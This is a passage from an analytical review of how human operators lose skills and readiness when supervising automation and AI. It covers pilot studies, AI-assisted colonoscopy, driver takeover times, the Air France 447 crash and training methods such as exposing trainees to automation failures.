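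The experimenters also secretly disabled the alerts that would normally report a fault, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When one altimeter gave false readings, five of the 16 pilots did not check the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, all but one pilot followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four or more times.

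Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let their minds wander. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show whether the inattention or the weaker skill came first. Years of inattention might erode the skill, or weaker navigators might let their minds wander more.

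The study is also limited because nobody had tested these pilots when they were new, so Casner and colleagues had to infer the fade from the pilots' early training and present errors. And they had no common scale for handling and navigation. A 10-knot deviation and a turn onto the wrong heading are both errors, but the tasks may not be equally hard, and even a pilot fresh from training might do worse at navigation. The results match those from 1971, which came from pilots whose starting level was known, and this makes the conclusion more believable. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, which people repeat until they no longer have to think about them.

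Other researchers have compared pilots who get different amounts of practice. In the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline. They flew an approach by hand in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although all had just passed their annual licence check.

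Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of the pilots' performance. But those who had hand-flown more approaches in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation between the number of approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, after allowing for total hours. Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than hand-flying experience over a whole career.

His figures support that conclusion less firmly than he suggests. Of 74 measures of flying, he lists 12 as significantly related to recent practice and six as significantly related to career experience. But the probabilities he gives imply that he used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. If both get the stricter two-sided test, only five measures are significantly related to recent practice, compared with six for career experience. The remaining evidence for recent practice is mainly about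 airspeed, which matters because poor speed control contributes to many accidents. Pilots also partly choose how often to switch off the autopilot. If those who fly well by hand choose to do it more, practice and skill will be correlated even if practice has little effect.

Choice matters less in a comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots, because long-haul pilots make few landings whatever they prefer. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, and 30 short-haul first officers, who had made an average of 16.6. The airline picked nearly all of them at random, which reduces the bias that arises when confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits of the licence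 test, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group (p is about 0.07). But the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice that of the first officers, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The captains were also 20 years older on average, and had left flight school 20 years earlier. Haslbeck and Hoermann therefore added short-haul captains and long-haul first officers in *Flying the Needles* (2016), for a total of 126 pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted precision better than any other factor they examined, including total experience and time since flight school. The aircraft could also explain the difference, because the long-haul pilots all flew the Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots the much lighter A320. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledge this in *Stirring the Pot* (2018), but assume that pilots can control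 both with similar precision because Airbus designed them to handle alike. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

Casner's team found handling largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that it erodes. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured it. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle that shows the deviation reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged all deviations, so their measure could show a loss of precision even when a pilot stayed within Casner's limits. Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's pilots also flew in harder conditions, with an engine out or gusty wind. Casner and colleagues themselves describe the decline in handling as "rustiness" and say pilots would benefit from more practice.

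Neither Ebbatson nor Haslbeck tested whether pilots could navigate without the computer or diagnose false instrument readings, so their results do not contradict the finding that cognitive skills fade more than manual ones. The two kinds of skill also overlap. The expert pilots Ebbatson interviewed said they hand-fly by predicting what the aircraft will do next. If that ability fades, a pilot will react late even if their control movements are still steady.

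None of these studies of working pilots measured how fast skills declined, because each pilot took part only once. The pilots' own impressions do not settle the question either. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% believed that automated flying had weakened their skills. But Haslbeck and colleagues report that airline pilots who flew below the standard for their certificate in Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) had overrated themselves.

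### Doctors who search with AI

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, and many now use AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen. Like many operators, these doctors look with the help of software, but this is not supervisory control because they still steer the camera and make the decisions.

The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the study's main results and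 lists it as the only direct evidence on deskilling that its search found.

A before-and-after comparison like this cannot show what would have happened without AI. Detection might have been falling anyway, or might vary with the season, and the study had no comparable centres that had not introduced AI to check against. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have been less likely to have adenomas. In Norwegian data, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance and 30% of patients with symptoms. If the gap were similar here, the share of surveillance patients would have to drop by more than 20 percentage points to explain a six-point fall in detection. That would be a large change, and the fall persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, so a change in patients is unlikely to explain all of it.

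The comparison also cannot separate a lost ability from a changed habit. These doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies, so they had little time to forget how. They may have got used to the software directing their eyes and searched less thoroughly on days without it. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travel less when the software is on.

If the cause is habit, detection should recover once the software is gone. The Norwegian data come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before,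 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, and their results fit that idea but do not establish it. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a lasting fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI also did not improve these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. A stronger test would take the AI away from doctors whose unaided detection had already dropped and measure how long they needed to recover.

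Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. Doctors who already detected many adenomas improved faster than before, while those who detected few did not. Over three years, though, doctors gain experience with or without AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Skills that people never acquire

All the pilots in Casner's study had learned basic instrument flying in their early training. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less of that training. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of plant operators. The evidence on people who learn with software from the start is mixed and comes mainly from programming and medicine.

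*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared beginners who could use Codex, an early AI code generator, while learning to program with beginners who could not. The Codex group wrote correct code far more often during training. After losing access to Codex, they did about as well as the other group, and a week later they did slightly better, though not significantly. Both groups also had to modify code by hand during training, so Codex did not replace all of their practice, and an AI that did the whole job might have a different effect.

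*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, AI has repeatedly improved people's immediate performance while leaving their later unaided ability unchanged or worse, though much depended on how people used it. The paper does not treat this as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, whereas records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but mostly capture what they produce with help. An operating organisation likewise can't tell what its new operators have learned if it records only how well they perform while the software is working.

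*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the practice records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, for signs that AI was replacing practice. Where those signs were stronger, skill grew more slowly, but only among users with no link to the rosters of two major international contests. Among newer users who reached the university contest, those whose records had shifted further towards these signs did better without AI. The paper suggests that qualifying for these contests screens out people who let AI practise for them and admits those who use it to practise more. Since the study is observational, the users who improved more slowly may instead have turned to AI because they were already struggling. If the paper's explanation is right, a test without AI can distinguish between two trainees whose work with AI looks identical.

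Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. They compared only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result. Pedersen's trial doesn't show whether training with AI helps beginners either, because even its less experienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before joining.

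None of these studies followed people who had learned to run a plant or fly an aircraft almost entirely through software and then had to do it without the software. The loss rates in the meta-analyses do not apply to them, because those rates describe how fast people lose skills they once learned.

### When fade does not matter

Losing a skill causes harm only if someone still needs it. If software is unavailable some of the time, a simple calculation shows whether relying on it is worth the loss. Suppose that an aid raises detection by g percentage points when it is on, and that relying on it lowers detection by f points when it is off. If it is on for a share p of the work, overall detection improves when

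p > f/(f + g).

Given the six-point fall from Poland and the 7.6-point gain among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the aid would have to be on for more than 44% of examinations for the gain to outweigh the fall. These numbers come from different doctors and slightly different measures, so they only illustrate the method. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the aid, so they would have no gain to offset any fade in their skills.

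An average like this is a poor guide when the software tends to stop working just when taking over is hardest. An autopilot may disconnect because sensors have failed, so the pilot has to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. Even if that happens only once in many thousands of flights, the aircraft's survival may depend on the pilot's skill. The safety analysis is a better guide. The operating organisation can let a skill fade if the system can stop safely by itself and no human action credited in the safety analysis depends on that skill. If a credited action does depend on it, the organisation has to provide practice.

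Regulators also need to be precise about which skill has become unnecessary. None of Casner's 16 pilots still practised navigating by radio beacon alone, yet nearly all of them could still tune a beacon. They struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and the next step. If airlines stop using the beacons, pilots will no longer need to know how to tune one, but they will still need to keep track of position and the next step, if only to notice when the flight computer is taking them to the wrong place.

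## Can a person take back control in time?

An operator who notices a failure and still has the skill to handle it may run out of time. Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in cars, where the driver may have only a few seconds to take over.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads a message on a phone, and a broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead. The driver has to notice an alert or the lorry, look at the road, understand what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and get hands and feet to the controls. The driver then has to stop the car or settle it in the new lane without hitting anyone else.

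Most studies reduce the process of taking back control to one number, the takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time from the alert or hazard to the driver's intervention. In many of the experiments it covers, timing stopped when the driver had turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way.

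Takeover time therefore leaves out all the work of stabilising the car. It may also leave out understanding and deciding, because a driver can stamp on the brake first and work out the situation afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. A short takeover time does not show whether the driver understood the situation before acting.

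### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Because each figure is an average over a group, the standard deviation understates how much individual drivers differ.

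To find out what makes takeovers slower or faster, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
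| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Visual task with hands free, rather than no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Driver can anticipate the alert | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Alert, rather than no alert | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover, rather than first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Alert by sound or vibration, rather than visual only | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |

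Age had no clear effect in these comparisons, although some studies compared drivers of about 20 with drivers of about 70.

Drivers took longer to take back control when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. The averages therefore partly reflect what drivers choose to do, so they don't show the least time a driver needs.

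The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered only how long people take to regain control. Liang (2025), a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, cites it as showing that people also take over better when they have more time, but Zhang and colleagues attribute that finding to an older review of eleven studies by Radlmayr and Bengler. Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver.

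The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average driver. Suppose drivers' takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 2% of drivers would then need more than 7 seconds, and about one in 370 would need more than 10.

The slowest takeovers probably take longer in real driving than in these studies. The averages leave out participants who never responded, and few experiments include drivers who are drunk or have fallen asleep. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. First takeovers took a second longer on average than later ones, and a driver whose software has worked for two years is more like someone facing a first takeover. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot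 show how much time is enough for safety.

### Failures that nobody announces

In 486 of the 520 conditions, the driver received an alert to take over. In the other 34, the driver could see a critical event on the road even without an alert, and timing started when that event began. In a silent failure, the software gives no alert and there may be nothing odd to see for a while, so the operator first has to discover that a takeover is necessary.

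An operator who checks once a minute takes 30 seconds on average just to discover a problem. That is 11 times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, so reacting half a second faster would hardly matter. For the same reason, the 0.58-second benefit in the table greatly understates how much an alert helps. It compares drivers who received an alert with drivers who responded to a hazard in front of them.

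An operator who has discovered the failure must then understand it, which also takes longer for someone who has only been watching. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

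Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route have to work out where they are, while people who watch a program choose it can follow along without doing so. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of results, and the dispute over whether professional crews lose awareness in the same way applies here too. If it is right, a louder alarm will help operators notice a problem sooner but won't help them understand it faster. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate divisions of work between person and computer as a way to keep operators involved.

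### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, gives the fullest account. The pilots received an alarm and took over promptly, but never regained control.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in charge. They were flying at night through cloud at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift.

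| Time after autopilot disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual and audible alarm signals the disconnection |
| 2–4 s | The aircraft rolls 8.4 degrees, and the pilot flying makes large inputs, including nose-up |
| 11 s | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
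| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

By the measure used in driving research, this takeover took between two and four seconds, about as long as the average driver takes in a simulator. But the pilot moved the sidestick almost from stop to stop as he tried to level the wings. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but the pilot lowered the nose too little.

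The original fault did not require a fast response. All the speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most before the stall disrupted them again. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots were supposed to control the aircraft's pitch and thrust. Even in its degraded mode, the aircraft would have stayed almost level if the pilot had made no nose-up or nose-down input. The pilot's first response used up most of the available time. The BEA wrote that "every passing second required a more purposeful corrective piloting input".

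The investigators attributed his excessive first inputs to emotional shock and startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden and alarming event. They considered surprise normal for any crew in that situation. But startle explains the first few seconds better than the next forty, and the investigators could not establish why he kept the nose up. They suggested, among other possibilities, that the rolling absorbed his attention or that he was half-consciously acting on an earlier wish to climb. They worked from recordings of the flight, which cannot measure startle directly.

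The cockpit messages and alerts made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but displayed only the consequences, in a rapid succession of messages. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Later, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, could then restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose up again.

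All three pilots held the required licences and ratings. In the 2008–09 training season, each had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but at low altitude and without the flood of messages. The co-pilots had done their simulator stall exercises at about 10,000 feet, expecting the warning and with their response prepared. Neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude. One had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to meet a recency rule, because he had not landed an A330 since 9 March. That landing kept his rating valid, but he got no practice from it in what he needed to do a few days later.

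This crew was probably not unusual. Investigators found that in earlier cases where Airbus crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise, none had applied the emergency manoeuvre. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The flights had stayed close to their paths without the crews using the existing procedure, yet this helped persuade the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities that the procedure controlled the risk.

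DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, reversing a 2023 acquittal, and fined each €225,000. Both said they would appeal. The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have been addressed sooner. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts this with an investigation that "focused mainly on the actions of pilots". That description is incomplete, because the investigators' report traces many of those actions to training, displays and assumptions about how crews behave.

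### Remote operators and several vehicles

For a remote operator, who supervises or controls a vehicle from elsewhere, the picture also takes time to arrive and the command takes time to go back. If these delays add up to half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres before the operator's response takes effect, and a car at 100 km/h travels another 14.

Delay can do more harm after the first input, when the operator is trying to stabilise the vehicle. Suppose the car is a distance x from the middle of its lane, and the operator steers it back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen. If the total delay is τ, the operator is responding to the error as it was τ seconds ago:

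dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

Here k is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay, which includes both the operator's reaction time and the link's delay. If kτ is below about 0.37 (1/e), the car returns smoothly to the middle. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), it overshoots and swings from side to side, but the swings die away. Above 1.57, they grow. With k at 1 per second, an operator steers smoothly if the delay is 0.3 seconds and overshoots if it is 0.5. Skilled operators can partly compensate by predicting where the car will be, and any operator can steer more gently or slow down. A takeover time that ends when the operator first touches the controls would leave out any swings that follow.

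Remote operators may also supervise several vehicles, and two vehicles may need help at once. Suppose one person supervises ten vehicles, and each needs help for two minutes in every two hours, at random times. The operator is busy for only about 17% of the shift, but when one vehicle starts to need help, the chance that at least one of the other nine already needs it is 1 − (59/60)⁹, or about 14%. The second vehicle then waits about a minute on average. With 20 vehicles, the chance of an overlap rises to about 27%. Queues raise both chances slightly.

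Requests for help will also come in clusters, as software failures do, when a storm or a road closure affects the whole fleet. An operator who has just been concentrating on one vehicle has to work out the next one's situation from scratch. One person can therefore supervise several vehicles safely only if each can stay safe without help while it waits, for example by stopping somewhere safe. Average workload is a poor basis for rules on how many vehicles a remote operator may supervise.

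### When a safety case can count on a takeover

Airbus had classed a total loss of airspeed readings as "major" on the assumption that pilots would control the flight path, diagnose the fault quickly and follow the procedure. The BEA concluded that these assumptions did not hold in the accident. The pilots' failure to control the flight path also prevented them from diagnosing the fault, so two defences that had seemed separate failed together. Boeing made a similar assumption about how quickly pilots would recognise a fault in the 737 MAX.

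After the accident, test pilots from the European aviation regulator reassessed blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" classification. But they knew the fault was coming, so their finding is weak evidence about ordinary crews.

To decide whether to count on an operator taking over, analysts need to compare the time available with the time needed. The time available runs from when the failure could first be noticed until recovery becomes impossible. Analysts should allow for a plausible first mistake by the operator, which can shorten this time. Air France 447 would have had far longer if its pilot had not raised the nose. The time needed starts at the same point and runs until the operator has stabilised the system. Analysts should base it on a slow but qualified operator who has had no warning, not the average volunteer.

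Training can sometimes close the gap between the time operators need to take control and the time a failure allows. If operators lose most of their time on diagnosis, practising with realistic faults may make them faster. But training can't shorten the delay in a video link or free an operator who is busy with another vehicle. If even well-trained operators need longer than the failure allows, the safety case must not rely on them to act, whatever licence they hold. Designers then have to provide an earlier warning, an automatic response or a way for the system to stop safely by itself.

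Even when crews seem to have enough time to take over, tests can justify only limited reliance on them. If 30 unwarned crews all take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000, and each crew can face a particular surprise only once. But a few failures among the first ten crews would be enough to show that the safety case cannot rely on the takeover.

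## Which training keeps operators ready?

Operators of reliable software get little practice at noticing its failures or taking over from it, so their employers have to provide that practice some other way. Telling operators that the software may fail is the cheapest method, but in experiments it is far less effective than letting them see it fail.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared only warning people that an automated aid can fail with also letting them see it fail. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The students then practised on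 ten faults. The aid caught all ten for half the students and missed two for the other half. The experimenters gave feedback after each practice run to make sure the second group knew about the misses.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid caught nine faults in a row and silently missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the miss before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. These seem to be eight of ten people and two of 11, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The aid missed another fault later in the session. By then the warned students had experienced a failure too, and the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice).

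The students who had experienced misses did better, probably because they checked the readings more often. When no alarm was showing, they called up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault in the test, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more when the aid gave no alarm. A trainer who demonstrates only missed alarms should therefore not expect trainees to become more sceptical of the software's advice.

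Reichenbach and colleagues studied how a larger group of 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from the aid. Two of the 44 students who had already seen one wrong diagnosis followed the next (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who were seeing their first (20.4%). Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen an early failure kept checking more of the relevant readings throughout (97% compared with 92%), although their trust in the aid gradually recovered.

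Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. Teaching them which displays to open would not have helped. Making trainees say what a reading implies before they accept the diagnosis might help, though this experiment did not test that.

These results seem partly at odds with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results for the warned students fit that conclusion. Experiencing failures made errors much rarer but did not eliminate them, which is consistent with the conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Nobody retested the students weeks later, and the effect may fade as the software keeps working.

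The warned students also show how a simulator can teach too much trust. The aid responded correctly to all ten faults in their practice sessions, which gave them good reason to rely on it despite the warning. Training can also teach too little trust. If the software fails in one exercise out of five, trainees may distrust it in service, where it fails once in 100,000 hours. To calibrate trainees' trust, instructors need to tell them how often the software fails in service and under what conditions.

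### Handing the work back from time to time

An operator who takes over an automated task has to look at its instruments again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual work improves later monitoring. Participants steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions while software handled the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the software. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. Both schedules improved monitoring.

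The result fits the earlier idea that people form a fixed view of a device and stop revising it, since ten minutes of manual work would interrupt that. But the experiment could show a benefit only for the 40 minutes of work that followed. The selective schedule requires less manual work, but it would be hard to copy in a real control room. The employer has to know who is monitoring poorly, and there are few chances to find out when the software almost never fails.

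Daeunert (2024), a former safety manager of the Frankfurt control tower, recommends regular work without automated aids in *Staying on Top of Automation*. He argues from experience that people can recognise bad advice from a system only if they know how to do the job without it, and he warns that pressure to cut costs reduces the opportunities to practise. In *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, Petitt (2018) points out that airline pilots have few chances to fly by hand and may get fewer under NextGen, the US programme to modernise air traffic control. Petitt also suspects that pilots' poor understanding of their aircraft could be a bigger problem than lost handling skill, in which case more hours at the controls would not address the bigger problem.

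Manual practice in service also carries its own risk, because a pilot who flies an approach by hand may make an error that the autopilot would not have made. Suppose an operator practises for n hours a year, each hour adds a probability r of an accident, and the operator faces λ real takeovers a year. If practice lowers the chance that a takeover ends in an accident by Δ, it saves more accidents than it causes when

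nr < λΔ.

The operator in the earlier example supervises software for 1,800 hours a year, and the software fails once in 100,000 hours, which gives 0.018 takeovers a year. If 20 hours of practice lowers the chance of a fatal mishandling by five percentage points, the practice is worthwhile as long as each hour adds less than 45 in a million to the risk of an accident. That limit is generous, but if the software fails a thousand times less often, it falls to 0.045 in a million, and practice in service could easily do more harm than good.

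Operating organisations can lower r by restricting practice to quiet periods and good weather. But easy practice probably lowers Δ as well, because real takeovers tend to happen at difficult moments. A simulator removes the physical risk, so the case for using one grows stronger as software becomes more reliable, provided that what operators learn in it carries over to the real system.

### Making practice unpredictable

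Pilots' recurrent checks use standard scenarios, and airlines can make the training for them just as predictable. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) cite work by Casner, Geven and Williams, among others, suggesting that skills taught this way are "brittle". Pilots can apply them in the test they rehearsed for, but perhaps not in an unexpected emergency that looks different.

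Landman's team tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated aircraft handled like a light twin-propeller plane, a type most of the pilots had not flown much. Each pilot practised for about 30 minutes, flying 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure. Ten pilots knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each exercise several times before moving on. The other ten practised the same failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side affected. Their runs came in pairs, and before the first run of each pair they knew only that something would go wrong.

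All the pilots then faced a new situation. One engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, a pilot using too much power on the good engine could no longer stop the aircraft rolling. To land, the pilots had to keep the speed up or descend steeply with little power, which none of them had practised.

Nine of the ten pilots whose practice was unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice was predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group reacted to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

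The pilots whose practice was unpredictable had been slower to identify the failures during training, so an instructor who judged the two methods by those results could have chosen the worse one.

The benefit again seems to have been specific. In a separate surprise test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault neither group had practised. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the problem or in how surprised they were. Each group had nine usable times, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, varied practice most likely taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, and they could apply that in a new setting. There is little sign that it taught them to handle surprises in general.

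Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the practice was very brief and the test came soon after it. They also moved three pilots between groups to balance their experience, so the assignment was not entirely random. These moves are unlikely to explain the result, since they put two instructors and a pilot with extra light-aircraft experience into the group that did worse.

### Refreshers and how often to repeat them

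Reactor and process operators may go years without starting an emergency procedure, so they depend on refreshers. A refresher can be a full exercise in a simulator, a walk through the procedure at the panel, or an hour with the manual. Research on skill loss supports using the full exercise for anything an operator must do under pressure, because people did far worse when test conditions differed from those in training. Reading may be enough to restore facts, such as the order of steps in a procedure, but it gives no practice in working out which procedure applies.

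The right interval between refreshers depends on how far above the required level each one leaves operators. At Tatel and Ackerman's average rate, accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month. If operators finish a refresher half a standard deviation above the required level on average, the average operator will drop to that level after about six months, and roughly half of them will be below it. Training them to a full standard deviation above it would double the interval. An operating organisation would have to measure the rate of decline for its own tasks.

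An organisation may instead plan to retrain people when the need arises. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows that existing staff then need spare skill to cover the delay before training takes effect. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. If the automation stops working today, existing staff have to cover this month and the next three, and by the last of these they have 0.9³, or 73%, of their present skill. They must therefore start with 37% more skill than the task requires. The margin can be smaller if doing the work by hand restores skill quickly, or if trained people are already due to arrive.

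### Planting faults in real work

Employers can also plant faults in the work itself. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and tells the screener afterwards whether he or she caught them. This makes a very rare event common enough to practise. The operator in the earlier example could expect 0.54 failures in a 30-year career. One planted fault a month would add 360 over that career, each with immediate feedback.

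Planting false items works best where they can be removed before they do any harm. For example, a deliberate error can be added to AI-written code for a reviewer to find, then removed before the code reaches customers. A false reading on a running reactor's display could lead the crew to take a dangerous action, so faults of that kind belong in a simulator.

Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The experiments on failure training suggest that learning from planted errors has the same limit. If screeners see only fictional guns and knives, they may get no better at finding an unfamiliar bomb. Employers also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

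Having far more planted faults than real ones carries a further risk. In the example the ratio is more than 600 to one, so an operator who spots a fault will have good reason to think it is a test. This does no harm if operators must treat every fault as real until someone tells them whether it was planted, but it is dangerous if they learn that they can respond slowly.

### What the US aviation regulator recommends

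*Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular (AC 120-123) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises airlines on manual flying and monitoring. The circular is not legally binding. It describes one acceptable way to meet binding training rules, and the FAA will consider other methods. Those rules already require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including recovering from a stall and flying with unreliable airspeed, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 faced.

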